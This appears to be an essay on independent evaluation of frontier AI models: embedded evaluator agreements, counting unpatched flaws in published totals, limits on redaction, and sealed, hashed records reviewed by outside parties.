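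The month before, OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be less willing to talk to evaluators.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. Under the terms it quotes from Apollo, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. One useful protection is that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

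None of this work would show whether early access helps or harms the people who get it. OpenAI's first assessments cover models in training and in internal use. Anthropic does not give METR access to customer data, which would probably include a Glasswing partner's repair records. Hospitals therefore have another reason to send their results directly to a research body.

Such a body could also try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. Before a hospital trial, the developer might claim that its model will shorten repairs by at least two days without raising outages by more than 10%. The research body would then have to report on both repair times and outages.

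### How to publish results that contain secrets

If a study finds unpatched flaws, the research body can publish the totals at once and the details after a repair. It has to include the unpatched flaws in the totals, or the delay will flatter the model. Suppose a study tracks 400 flaws. Hospitals have patched 300 of them, in 14 days on average, and the other 100 have been open for 60 days so far. A report on the patched flaws alone would give an average of 14 days. The average for all 400 will be at least

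(300 × 14 + 100 × 60) ÷ 400 = 25.5 days.

The delay also needs a deadline, such as 30 days after a patch or one year after the discovery, whichever comes first. If the developer thinks publication would still be dangerous at that point, someone outside the company should decide whether to extend the delay.

Trade secrets rarely prevent a study from publishing its main result, because a result such as a hospital's repair time doesn't reveal how the developer built the model. A vague definition of confidential information is a greater danger, since it could let a developer suppress an embarrassing outage rate. The contract should list the categories of information that the developer may redact and state that it may not redact the agreed outcomes.

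Readers also need to know whether a redaction matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside four companies, states that, except where noted, no withheld information was important to its conclusions. A study of early users could include the same statement, signed by the research body instead of the developer.

Some details may be too dangerous to publish even after a delay. If a trial found that a model helped novices make a toxin, the research body could publish the success rates without the instructions that worked. Even the success rates might be risky to publish if attackers could use them to choose which model to steal.

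For such cases, a government institute could keep a sealed record of the full data and analysis. The research body would publish a hash of the record, as Anthropic does for individual flaws, so that any change could be detected. Vetted reviewers could read the record straight away and say whether it supports the public conclusions. METR did something similar when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages missing from the public version and tried to show where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

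The study's protocol should specify when the institute will consider opening the record, for instance after the developer retires the model. If the model is involved in a serious incident before then, investigators should get the record immediately.
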